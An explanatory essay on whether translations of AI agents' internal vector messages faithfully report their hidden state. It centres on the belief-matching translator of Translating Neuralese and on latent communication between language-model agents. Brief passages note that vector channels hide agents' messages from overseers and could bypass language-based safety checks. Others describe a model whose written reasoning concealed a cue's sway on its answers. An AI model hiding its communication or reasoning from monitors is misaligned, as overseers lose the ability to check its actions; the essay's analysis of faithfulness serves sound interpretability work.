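# Whether translations of an AI agent's messages faithfully report its hidden state

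## Agents, hidden states and translators

AI agents that work together can send each other vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. People cannot read these vectors, so researchers build translators that turn them into a language such as English. A translation can read well, or help someone predict what an agent will do next, but still misreport the internal numbers that produced the agent's behaviour.

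Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied the problem with a driving game. Two cars share a map of eight by eight squares. Each has its own random start and goal, and neither can see the other. They have to cross a junction without colliding. At every step, each car moves forward or back, turns left or right, or waits, and sends the other car a vector of 64 numbers. The cars' network learned to drive and to communicate at the same time, by trial and error. Nobody assigned meanings to the numbers. Andreas and colleagues call the resulting code "neuralese". Paid online workers also played the game, using typed messages of one to three words, after reading that they were driving "in a thick fog".

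Suppose a car sends one of these vectors and then waits at the edge of the junction. An English translation would have to match the code the cars use, and several codes would keep them from colliding. The cars might transmit their coordinates at every step, or signal only when they enter and leave the junction. "At the west entrance" and "about to enter" could both be true of the waiting car, but they would translate messages in different codes. The vector may also depend on something no longer in view, such as a message that arrived three steps earlier.

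### The parts of the exchange

An *agent* is a system that takes in information and chooses actions. In the driving game, both cars run the same trained network, which takes three inputs at each step. The *observation* is what the car receives from the world at that moment: its position and heading, its goal, and which of five road layouts it is on. The *memory* is a vector of 256 numbers carried over from the previous step. The third input is the other car's last message. The network uses these inputs to compute a new memory, a new message and a score for every possible action.

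The *hidden state* is all the numbers inside an agent's network at a given moment, including its memory. An *activation* is one vector from that set, read at a chosen layer (a stage of the network's computation) and, in a language model, at a chosen position in the text. Usage varies. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of agents that exchange internal vectors, uses "hidden state" only for the output of a complete block of the network and "activation" for any intermediate result. A *message* is whatever one agent passes to another, whether symbols, words or a vector.

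A *translator* is any procedure that maps a message or an activation to ordinary language. Andreas and colleagues used a dictionary that paired vectors with phrases the human players had typed. Newer translators are often language models. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call the model under study the *target*. They call the second model, which receives the target's activations and puts them into words, the *verbalizer*. The *listener* is the person or model that reads the translation and draws conclusions from it.

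### Beliefs as probabilities

A driver who cannot see the other car still has some idea of where it might be. A probability distribution represents that idea by assigning each possible situation a non-negative number, with the numbers adding up to 1. In a made-up example, the listener starts with a probability of 0.5 that the other car is approaching the junction, 0.25 that it is inside the junction, and 0.25 that it is past it.

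Bayesian updating is the rule for changing these numbers when evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as setting every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. A vector seldom rules out a whole situation, so the listener has to split each situation into two cases, one where the car sends this vector and one where it doesn't. Suppose the car sends the vector (or one close enough to count as the same) 20 per cent of the time when approaching, 80 per cent when inside and 40 per cent when past. The cases with the vector then have weights of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, and the cases without it drop to zero. The remaining weights sum to 0.4, and dividing each by 0.4 gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

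The result depends on the listener knowing how often the car sends that vector in each situation. A listener who is wrong about these frequencies will form the wrong belief from the same message. Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that people and networks don't generally compute these frequencies explicitly, but treat both as if they do.

Now suppose two English phrases are on offer as translations, and each would leave the listener with its own distribution:

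| Other car is | Before any message | After the vector | After "crossing now" | After "all clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| inside | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| past | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. For a distribution P and a substitute Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [ P(x) / Q(x) ],

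where the sum runs over the situations x and the answer comes out in bits. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and grows as they part. With P as the belief after the vector and Q as the belief after "crossing now", the three terms are 0.25, −0.29 and 0.25, which makes 0.21 bits. For "all clear" they are 0.25, 1.00 and −0.40, or 0.85 bits. "Crossing now" is therefore the closer translation, though its listener ends up surer than the vector warrants (0.75 against 0.5 for "inside"). The order of P and Q matters: swapping them for "crossing now" gives 0.19.

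Andreas and colleagues choose translations by a version of this measure, averaged over the circumstances in which a message occurs.

### What a translation can be about

Each row in the table is a place on the map, not a value in the speaking car's hidden state, so a phrase could get a perfect score of zero without anyone having examined that state. A translation may describe the situation the agent was in, the information its hidden state holds, or the part of that information that drove its action.

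An imagined case shows how these differ. Car A has stopped just west of the junction. Two steps ago, a message from car B left a trace in A's memory, the kind normally left when B approaches from the south. B has since backed away, but the trace remains. A's memory also contains a count of the steps since the start, currently six. Changing the count would leave A waiting, but erasing the trace would make it drive on.

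"The road from the south is clear" is true of the situation and would help a listener guess where the cars were. But it misreports A's memory, which holds the opposite, and makes the wait look pointless. "Car B is coming from the south" is false about the road, but it matches A's memory and gives the reason A stopped. "Six steps have gone by" is true of both the situation and the memory, but it doesn't explain why A waited.

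Each claim needs its own check. We can check a claim about the situation by looking at the map. To check a claim about what the state holds, we have to examine the network's numbers, and to check a claim about what drove the action, we have to change some of those numbers and watch what the car does. The message is only 64 numbers that the network computes from its inputs, so it may omit the step count, the trace, or both. A translator that receives only the message has no direct access to what it omits.

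Language models raise a similar problem. In an example from Li and colleagues, a target model has read some text about a person named Alice, and a verbalizer has to name her country of origin from the target's activations. The verbalizer may find the country in the activations, or it may recover only the text about Alice and supply the country from its own knowledge. The answer could be right in both cases, but in the second it doesn't show whether the target knew the country.

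### Plausible and faithful

Research on explaining language models already had terms for part of this problem. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible when it convinces people, and faithful when it accurately reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains each of a model's decisions. This training makes its explanations more plausible, but nothing in it ties them to the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when the stakes are high, such as when a judge reads why a system expects a defendant to reoffend.

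A translation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to a model's answer. Instead, it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answer. A translator for the cars could similarly print a fluent phrase when the junction was safe and gibberish when it was not. Drivers would crash less often, but they would not learn what the vectors carried.

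Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This is a good argument against judging faithfulness by reading explanations, but it does not rule out experiments on the network, which people can run without understanding it beforehand.

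They also want faithfulness measured by degree, for a particular model and task or a particular region of inputs, rather than treated as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. For example, it would be useful to know if a dictionary for the cars was dependable for vectors sent near the junction but poor for the rest.

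The meaning of "faithful" has broadened since 2020. Jacovi and Goldberg applied it to accounts of the reasoning behind a decision, which is information the model used. Li and colleagues apply it to descriptions of activations, and they test whether a description reflects the target model's knowledge or the verbalizer's. Their use is closer to accuracy about what the state holds. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) set a stricter standard, since a sentence can contain enough information to pick out one activation among many and still be wrong about what that activation does. A faithful translation is therefore accurate about the hidden state, but a claim of faithfulness is incomplete unless it specifies whether the accuracy concerns information the state holds or information the agent used. For example, "Six steps have gone by" accurately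 reports what is in car A's memory, but it is not a faithful explanation of why the car waits.

### Language-model agents that exchange vectors

The question now has practical importance beyond simple settings such as cars on an eight-by-eight grid, because language models can exchange vectors too. Teams of language-model agents normally communicate in text. The sender converts its internal computation into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the receiver converts the tokens back into internal vectors. In *latent communication*, the sender passes on its internal vectors directly. Liu's survey covers eighteen such methods, up to July 2026, and sorts them partly by what they send: embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input), hidden states, or key-value caches (the stored record that a model consults as it generates text).

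Hidden states are attractive as messages because they can carry more information than tokens. Liu puts the information in a single token at no more than 15 to 17 bits and the raw size of one hidden-state vector at over 40,000 bits. The larger figure is the vector's capacity, and a receiver may use very little of the information in it.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interlat, a system in which one model sends another its hidden states instead of text. The first model writes a plan for a task in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and the system saves the last-layer vector from which the model predicts each token. A small trained adapter adjusts these vectors, and a second model, which has to carry out the task, receives them in sequence in place of the plan's words. A seven-billion-parameter receiver completed 70.5 per cent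 of tasks of a familiar kind, compared with 64.3 per cent when the same setup supplied the plan as text and 62.1 per cent with no message at all. A model that Du and colleagues trained on full written plans reached 67.1 per cent, so the advantage over text is smaller when the text-based agent is properly trained. These success rates alone cannot show whether the receiver responds to the content of the vectors or merely to their presence.

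Newer methods need less preparation. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits the sender's final-layer vectors to the receiver's input using a fixed geometric transformation, without training. It reports the best or joint-best score on 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.

Communication between agents through hidden states is still mostly laboratory work. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, observe that deployed teams of agents all communicate in text, and they cite a controlled study in which a latent channel matched text but never outperformed it. In their own experiments, internal vectors from one family of models were of no use to a receiver from another.

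*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) counts readability by bystanders among the benefits of a shared language, and agents that switch to vectors lose that benefit. Du and colleagues acknowledge that unreadable messages complicate debugging, monitoring and the analysis of failures, and that agents could in theory use them to get around safety mechanisms that work on language. With Interlat's full-length messages, an overseer can at least read the plan the sender wrote while producing the vectors, although the vectors may carry more than the plan. Du and colleagues also trained a sender to compress its message to as few as eight vectors, which made the message up to 24 times faster to produce. That sender feeds each vector back into itself as the next input and never chooses a word, so an overseer has no original wording to consult if the translation is wrong. *Receiver-Conditioned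 Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) notes that such steps in a related system correspond to no token and exist only as vectors.

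## Translation by matching a listener's beliefs

A French-to-English translator can learn from documents in both languages. No documents exist in both English and the cars' code, because nobody speaks both. Andreas and colleagues instead had two separate sets of records, one of agents playing with agents and one of people playing with people.

One way to connect the records is to match them by situation. If the agent sends a certain vector from a certain square, and people on that square usually type "going", then "going" becomes the translation. Ordinary statistical machine translation works similarly and uses the phrase that most often occurs alongside the foreign one. The method goes wrong when the two groups follow different strategies. In slides for a talk on the paper, Andreas and colleagues give the example of a difficult mathematical formula, to which some speakers respond "not sure"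 or "dunno" and others "yes" or "no". Matching these answers by situation would make "yes" a translation of "not sure". The same problem arises with the cars, because a person might type "in the intersection" from a square where an agent transmits its exact move from one pair of coordinates to the next.

The method in *Translating Neuralese* compares what a listener could conclude from each message. It builds on the idea, which the slides credit to the philosopher Donald Davidson, that the conditions under which a sentence is true give its meaning. Andreas and colleagues replace true and false with probabilities and define a message's meaning as the belief it produces in a listener who knows how speakers use it. Both a vector of numbers and an English phrase can have a meaning in this sense, so the belief can serve as an intermediate language between the two.

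### The belief a message induces

Let z be a message, x_a the situation the speaker observes and x_b the situation the listener observes. The belief that z induces is the probability of each possible x_a, given z and x_b:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′_a) · p(x′_a, x_b)

This is the update from the junction example with x_b added. Here p(x_a, x_b) is how often the two situations occur together, and the sum runs over every situation x′_a that the speaker might be in. A driver who can see that the road layout has only one crossing will draw a different conclusion from "coming through" than a driver on a layout with three.

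The quantity p(z | x_a) describes how the agent uses z if z is a vector, or how the people who played the game used z if it is an English phrase, regardless of the phrase's dictionary meaning. If players typed "done" only after reaching their goal, then "done" means that the speaker is at the goal.

### Matching beliefs or matching actions

A rival definition takes the meaning of a message to be what it makes the listener do, written p(u | z, x_b), where u is the listener's action. Andreas and colleagues use a small game with three shapes to show how the two definitions can conflict. *Learning from Language* (Andreas, 2018), a doctoral thesis with a fuller version of the paper, gives the sizes of the shapes.

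One player secretly receives a large square, a large hexagon or a small circle, and sends the other player a word. The other player must then pull a lever labelled "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The speaker's language has a separate word for each shape, but the listener's has only "few", for shapes with few sides (the square), and "many", for shapes with many (the hexagon and the circle). The translator has to put "hexagon" into the listener's language.

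If the three shapes are equally likely, the words produce these beliefs:

| Word | Square (large) | Hexagon (large) | Circle (small) | Divergence from "hexagon" | Best lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | large |
| "many" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | either |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | large |

The divergences here are in nats because the mathematics below requires the natural logarithm. (One bit is ln 2 nats.) Only the hexagon has any probability after "hexagon", so each divergence has a single term. For "many" it is 1 × ln(1/0.5), or ln 2. For "few" it is 1 × ln(1/0), which is infinite because "few" rules out the shape the speaker meant.

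Belief matching therefore translates "hexagon" as "many". The listener correctly learns that the shape has many sides, but has no better than an even chance of pulling the right lever. Action matching translates "hexagon" as "few". The listener then pulls the correct lever, "large", but is wrongly certain that the shape is a square.

The false translation is also more useful. Players who share the poorer language and use it honestly can win at most two out of three rounds. A translator that sent "few" for both large shapes and "many" for the circle could win every round, as long as the listener broke the tie after "many" by pulling "small".

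Andreas and colleagues concede that matching actions would be the natural choice if they only wanted people and agents to work together. They matched beliefs because they also wanted to help people "form true beliefs about the systems' computational processes and representational abstractions". The shapes game supports half of this argument by showing that rewarding a translator for good actions can also reward misleading translations. But β is a belief about x_a, the situation in front of the speaker, and it can be true without describing the speaker's computation correctly.

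Belief matching also penalizes excess detail far more than vagueness. A vague translation has a finite divergence, but one that excludes a possibility the original message leaves open has an infinite divergence. Suppose the translator has to put "many" into the richer language. The belief after "many" is split between the hexagon and the circle, and every word in the richer language rules out at least one of them. "Hexagon", "circle" and "square" therefore all have infinite divergence, so the method cannot rank "hexagon" or "circle" above "square", although "square" is plainly worse.

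### Scoring and choosing a phrase

In the shapes game the listener sees nothing, so there is only one belief to compare for each word. In most games the belief depends on what the listener sees, x_b, so two messages can produce the same belief in one context and different beliefs in another. If the only red object in a scene is also the only round one, "red" and "round" pick out the same object, but they can pick out different objects in another scene. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) extended this approach by working out what a message would pick out in other possible games as well as in the original one.

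*Translating Neuralese* handles context by averaging. The score for translating z as z′ is

q(z, z′) = Σ p(x_a, x_b | z, z′) · D( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of situations and D is the KL divergence. The weight on each pair is proportional to p(x_a, x_b) · p(z | x_a) · p(z′ | x_a). A pair of situations therefore counts for most when it is common in the game and when the speaker could plausibly have sent either message. A score of zero means that the two messages induce the same belief wherever the weight is positive.

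To translate a vector, the method computes the score q for every phrase on a fixed list and selects the phrase with the lowest score. In an example on the slides, "going north" scores 0.5, "crossing the intersection" 2.3, "I'm done" 0.2 and "after you" 9.7, so the translation is "I'm done".

No shape calls for both "hexagon" and "few", so every weight for that pair is zero and q is undefined. The infinite divergence in the table comes from comparing the two beliefs directly, without the weighting. Networks that estimate frequencies seldom produce an exact zero, which avoids the problem in practice. But a phrase that shares only a few contexts with a vector still gets its score almost entirely from those contexts.

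Computing q exactly would mean summing over every situation that either player could be in, for every phrase on the list. Andreas and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Draw a number of pairs (x_a, x_b) from the situations that occur in the game.
2. For each pair, keep x_b and draw another situation that the speaker might have been in. This is the *distractor*.
3. Give each pair the weight p(z | x_a) · p(z′ | x_a), then scale the weights so that they sum to 1.
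4. For each pair, compute the divergence between the two beliefs over just the real situation and the distractor.
5. Add up these divergences, each multiplied by its weight.

The made-up beliefs from the junction example show what step 4 does. Suppose the sampled car is inside the junction and the distractor is a car past it. After the vector, the listener gives these situations probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, or two thirds and one third once scaled to sum to 1. After "crossing now", the scaled probabilities are six sevenths and one seventh, and after "all clear" they are the reverse. The divergence is 0.11 for "crossing now" and 0.71 for "all clear", so "crossing now" is the better match. If the distractor is an approaching car instead, "all clear" is the better match, at 0.06 against 0.11. After "all clear", the listener considers "inside" and "approaching" equally likely, and those even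 odds are closer to the vector's two-to-one odds than the six-to-one odds of "crossing now" are. A single distractor can therefore mislead, and the estimate becomes dependable only over many samples.

The procedure also needs the frequencies p(z | x_a), which can't be found by counting when the message is a vector, because the same 64 numbers hardly ever recur exactly. During training, Andreas and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every message, which spreads the probability over neighbouring vectors. Alongside the agent, they trained a smaller network to predict the agent's message from its current inputs, without its memory. They trained the same kind of network to predict which phrase a human player would type.

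The translator chose from a short list of phrases and could not combine them or produce new ones. For driving, the list contained every message that people had sent more than three times. For a game about colours, it contained single words that appeared at least five times in a set of colour names. For a game about birds, it contained the 50 most common two-word phrases in a set of descriptions.

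### How much reward a translation can cost

The score q takes no account of the listener's actions, and the shapes game shows that matching beliefs can lead to a wrong one. Proposition 1 of the paper limits the damage. It applies to a simplified game in which the speaker observes x_a and sends one message, and the listener observes x_b and takes one action u. Both then receive a reward r(x_a, x_b, u) between 0 and 1. The listener is rational in the sense of choosing whichever action has the highest expected reward under the listener's own belief. If the score between the message and its translation is at most D, then

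expected reward with the translation ≥ expected reward with a shared language − √(2D).

The proof shows that a small divergence between beliefs leads to only a small difference between rewards. It uses the *total variation distance* δ, the largest gap between the probabilities that two beliefs give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence between two beliefs is at least 2δ². By Jensen's inequality, the average of δ² is at least the square of the average δ. So if the average KL divergence is at most D, the average δ is at most √(D/2).

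In a given context, a listener who understands the original message might brake, while a listener who has only the translation might drive on. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, exchanging one belief for the other changes the expected reward of any fixed action by at most δ. Braking's expected reward is therefore at most δ lower under the translated belief than under the original. The second listener prefers driving on, so under the translated belief its expected reward is at least as high as braking's. Returning to the original belief lowers the expected reward of driving on by at most another δ. Driving on therefore loses at most 2δ relative to braking, and averaging over contexts gives a bound of 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

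The published proof weights contexts inconsistently. Its bound on the average δ weights them by how likely they are when both messages are plausible, p(x_b | z, z′), but its comparison of rewards weights them by p(x_b). The argument is sound as written if the messages don't affect which contexts are likely. Otherwise, a translation could match well in the contexts that q weights heavily and badly in others where the listener still has to act.

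Even where it holds, the guarantee is weak unless D is very small:

| Score D (nats) | Largest possible fall in expected reward, √(2D) |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no translation can lower the expected reward by more than 1, and the proposition rules out nothing once D reaches 0.5. The best available translation of "hexagon" has a divergence of 0.69, which is above this threshold. "Crossing now", the better of the two phrases in the junction example, has a divergence of 0.14 nats, so the bound would allow the expected reward to fall by up to 0.54. Andreas and colleagues present the proposition as a source of intuition about idealised games. They report guesses and rewards in their results tables rather than values of q, so the tables do not show whether the bound ruled out any loss for the real messages.

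### Finding the matching human strategy

Proposition 2 addresses the problem that made pairing by situation fail. People play in different ways, and an agent may use a strategy that only a few of them share. Some drivers report where they are on the map, while others report their position relative to something else. In a colour game, one person might separate two colours by lightness and another by hue.

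Suppose that the human strategies share no phrases. Suppose also that for every vector the agent sends, one strategy has a phrase that scores exactly zero, while every phrase from the other strategies scores above zero. Because the translator picks the phrase with the lowest score, it will then use only phrases from the matching strategy, however rare they are.

A made-up case shows how this differs from the conventional method, which pairs messages by situation. An agent spends a tenth of its time at the west entrance and sends a certain vector only from there. In every location, 90 per cent of people type "going". The other 10 per cent at the west entrance type "west entrance", which nobody types anywhere else. Pairing by situation translates the vector as "going", because that is nine times as common at the west entrance. But a listener who reads "going" still gives the west entrance a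 probability of 0.1, so the message's divergence from the vector is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Belief matching chooses "west entrance" because its divergence is zero.

Andreas and colleagues note that the condition on overlap can be relaxed so that the strategies need only use different phrases in each particular situation, though the result may then be a blend of strategies. The requirement for a perfect match is harder to relax. If no person ever played the agent's way, the proposition does not apply, but the method still returns whichever phrase on the list scores lowest. A reader who sees only the phrase cannot tell whether it is a close match or a poor one that scored better than the rest, so a dictionary built this way would be safer if it printed q beside each entry.

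### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In the colour game, two players see the same two colours. One player knows which colour is the target and sends a message, and the other has to pick the target. The bird game works the same way with photographs. The human words for both games came from existing datasets of colour names and bird descriptions. For the third, the driving game, the researchers recorded 382 games between pairs of paid workers, with more than 2,000 messages. They used 282 games for training and 100 for testing.

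In the main test, a listener received a translated message and two possible situations, and had to choose the one in which the agent had sent it. Random guessing would be right half the time. The listener was a simple model standing in for a person. It scored how well a set of words fit a situation, and it agreed with real people on 77 to 83 per cent of judgments, depending on the game.

The researchers compared belief matching with two baselines. The random baseline picked a training message at random. The direct baseline, which is the conventional method, chose the phrase that most often goes with the vector. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. Its last two columns show how well the proxy did with people's own messages and an agent did with another agent's untranslated vectors.

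| Game | Random phrase | Direct | Belief matching | Human messages | Agent to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 50 | 72 | 86 | 83 | 100 |
| Birds | 50 | 57 | 75 | 77 | 95 |
| Driving | 50 | 45 | 57 | 77 | 85 |

Belief matching beat the direct method in every game. With birds, it came within two points of the human descriptions. With colours, the translated vectors were more useful to the listener than people's words. Andreas and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had found a better strategy than the people in the dataset, and that translation preserved it. But the comparison favours the agent, which learned to tell the target apart from a particular alternative, while the people who supplied the colour names and bird descriptions were not playing this game.

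Driving was much harder. The listener guessed correctly from 57 per cent of translations. That is seven points better than chance, about a quarter of the 27-point improvement that human messages gave. This is partly because one short message often fits many positions in a long drive, and even agents that shared a code identified only 85 per cent of situations. But those agents still scored 28 points higher using the vectors than the listener did using the English translations. The paper gives no margins of error, which matters more for a lead of seven points over chance than for one of 36.

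Translation in the other direction, from English into vectors, gave a similar ranking. Agents that received translated human messages guessed correctly 73 per cent of the time with colours, 60 per cent with birds and 61 per cent with driving. The direct method reached 70, 55 and 45 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether translation helped a person and an agent drive together. They replayed a person's moves and messages exactly from a recorded human game, while an agent drove the other car and received the messages in translation. Two agents with a shared code earned an average reward of 1.93 and completed 71 per cent of their tasks. With random translations, the mixed pair earned 1.35 and completed 64 per cent. The direct method raised the reward to 1.49 and belief matching raised it to 1.54, with 67 per cent of tasks completed under each.

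Belief matching earned a slightly higher reward than the direct method but didn't complete more tasks. The completion rate with random messages was close to the rate for two agents, which suggests the agent could do much of its driving without understanding its partner. The test also provides little evidence about reading an agent's messages, since it only covered translation from English into vectors and the replayed human ignored everything the agent sent.

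The translations give some idea of what the scores mean. For one pair of birds, the best phrases for the agent's message about the first were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown". For the second, they were "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". Andreas and colleagues conclude that the agent distinguished birds by coarse features such as size and colour. In the colour game, the translations of one message were, in order of score, "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple".

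The driving phrases matched to a single message are less similar in meaning. The three best translations of one message were "at goal", "done" and "left to top". For another they were "you first", "following" and "going down". An English speaker would not treat "you first" and "going down" as alternatives, since drivers use the first to give way and the second to report a direction. The two can score alike because the method compares the situations in which people typed them. If drivers who gave way were often heading down the map, both phrases would lead a listener to similar guesses about where the speaker was.

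These early experiments used small networks and lists of phrases no more than three words long. Andreas suggested in the thesis that the same approach could describe a single unit inside an image-recognition network by summarising the images that activate it most in a phrase. Later work moved from fixed dictionaries to free text. For example, in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) used machine-translation networks to turn agents' invented languages into English without paired examples. They found that these languages were easier to translate when the agents had learned them in games with more varied content.

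## Correct guesses that miss the hidden state

When a listener reads a translated message and correctly guesses the agent's situation, it is natural to conclude that the translation reports the agent's state. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

1. What the listener guesses is the agent's hidden state, or at least something that determines it.
2. The listener gets the answer from the translation, and reads the translation as a person would.
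3. The answer that counts as correct comes from the agent, and not from what a person would say about the same situation.

Any of these can be false while the guesses stay correct.

### Observation and memory

*Translating Neuralese* uses "hidden state" in two senses. In the guessing test it means the speaker's situation, which the listener cannot see, and in an appendix it means the memory vector inside the speaker's network. Andreas and colleagues match only beliefs about the situation. The situation includes facts that another driver can learn only from the message, such as the car's goal, but the speaker's network receives all of it from outside.

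The messages themselves depend on memory as well. The car's network defines p(z | x, h), the probability of sending vector z given the observation x and the memory h. The translation method uses p(z | x) instead, which is an average over all the memories the car might have in that situation:

p(z | x) = Σ p(z | x, h) · p(h | x).

Andreas and colleagues estimated this average with their smaller network, which never receives the memory h, because that was simpler than removing h with an extra sampling step. The shortcut may have made the average less accurate, but an exact average would also have removed the memory from the translation.

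The omission probably matters little with colours and birds, where the speaker describes something it can currently see, but it matters more in the driving game, where earlier messages can still affect what a car does.

A made-up example shows what the method can miss. A car's memory holds either "go" or "yield", each with probability 0.5 regardless of the car's position. The car sends vector A when its memory holds "go" and vector B when it holds "yield". As in the earlier junction example, the listener starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 that the car is approaching, inside or past the junction. The car sends A half the time in each position, so the weights after A are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Scaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the same probabilities the listener started with. The result is the same for B.

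Since A and B produce the same belief in every context, the score q between them is zero. Every English phrase has the same score against A as against B, so both vectors get the same translation. If people type "careful" equally often in all three positions, it scores zero against both vectors and counts as a perfect translation of each. If they also type "going" and "waiting" equally often everywhere, those phrases score zero too, and the scores give no basis for choosing "going" for the vector that means "go".

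In this version, a guessing test would at least hint at the problem, because neither vector helps the listener locate the car. Now suppose the car has six vectors, one for each combination of position and memory. The two vectors it can send while approaching both make the listener certain that it is approaching. If people type "coming up" only while approaching, that phrase scores zero against both vectors, and the listener locates the car correctly every time. The translation still omits whether the car is about to drive on or wait. A test that only asks for the car's position can't expose this omission, but watching people drive alongside the car could, since a driver who reads "coming up" doesn't know whether to brake.

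### Adding memory to the guess

One reply is to make the memory part of what the listener has to guess. The belief would then be

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a, h_a | z, x_b),

where h_a is the speaker's memory. In the example, A would make the listener certain of "go" and B certain of "yield". The two beliefs would have an infinite divergence, and no phrase could be a perfect translation of both.

Researchers could do the agent's half of this calculation. Its network already gives the probability of each message for a given observation and memory, and they could record which memories occur by running more games.

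The human half is harder because researchers would have to estimate how often a person types "waiting" when their memory is a particular vector of 256 numbers, and people don't have such vectors. Researchers would first have to sort the agent's memories into kinds that people also have, such as an intention to go or to yield. To do that, they would need a probe (a small classifier trained to read one property from the network's numbers) or an experiment in which they change the memory and observe what the car does. Either way, they would have to interpret the hidden state before they could translate messages about it.

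Another option is to match beliefs about the speaker's whole history, meaning everything it has observed and received since the game began. People have histories too, so this wouldn't require interpreting the memory first. The network computes its memory from earlier inputs, so if an earlier message had set the memory to "yield", a belief about histories could separate the two vectors. But the recorded human games contain only about 2,000 messages, probably too few to learn how people's wording depends on everything that came before. The listener would also learn only what the car had encountered, and the network's memory may have lost some of that or recorded it wrongly.

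### A model in place of a person

The listener in the guessing test was a model that Andreas and colleagues trained on the human records to stand in for a person. It is a *bag-of-words* model, which uses the words in a sentence but not their order. It therefore gives "left to top", one of the driving translations, the same score as "top to left", although a driver would read them as opposite directions.

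The proxy's rate of agreement with real people limits how far its scores could be from theirs. The test offers two possible answers, so whenever the proxy and a person disagree, exactly one of them is right. A person's score can therefore differ from the proxy's by no more than the rate of disagreement:

| Game | Proxy's correct guesses (%) | Agreement with people (%) | Possible range for people (%) |
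|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 86 | 83 | 69–100 |
| Birds | 75 | 77 | 52–98 |
| Driving | 57 | 77 | 34–80 |

The ends of each range are unlikely, because they would require every disagreement to favour the same side. The calculation also assumes that the proxy agrees with people as often on translated messages as it did in the original check. Even so, the colour translations would almost certainly help people, while the driving result is compatible with no benefit.

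Errors like these do more damage when a translator learns from the proxy than when the proxy only scores finished translations. Suppose people would guess correctly 60 per cent of the time with any of 50 phrases, but the proxy's errors spread its scores for those phrases between 50 and 70 per cent. A translator that picks phrases by some unrelated rule will score about 60 per cent on average, because the errors mostly cancel out. A translator that tries every phrase and keeps the one with the highest score will reach 70 per cent, because it selects the phrase that the proxy overrates most, but people will still guess correctly only 60 per cent of the time.

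Andreas and colleagues used their proxy only for scoring. Their translator chose phrases by comparing beliefs, so it was not optimized to exploit the proxy's mistakes. The two are not fully independent, though, because the translator's model of how people use phrases was also trained on human records and may share some of the proxy's errors.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, optimised against a proxy. They worked with the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, rather than with translated vectors. In one experiment they planted a cue in a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second model, the *simulator*, read the reasoning and predicted how the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning until the simulator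 got it right, up to ten times. Training then made the successful versions more likely.

On one set of questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. After training, the model wrote in one case that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". This was accurate, since the model gave the opposite answer when the user's opinion was absent. Optimising against a proxy can therefore produce more informative text. Checking the simulator's predictions against the model's actual behaviour helped here, because text that swayed the simulator without making its predictions accurate earned no reward.

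The improvement was narrow. On general follow-up questions, rather than planted cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, it rose just as it did for a simulator that never saw the reasoning, because the model's answers had become easier to predict and not because its explanations had become more useful. Hase and Potts also found that training on cues did not improve results on general questions, or vice versa. Cues that argued against an answer remained difficult. A combined measure of detections and false alarms rose from 53 to 57 per cent for these cues, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 per cent for cues in favour of an answer.

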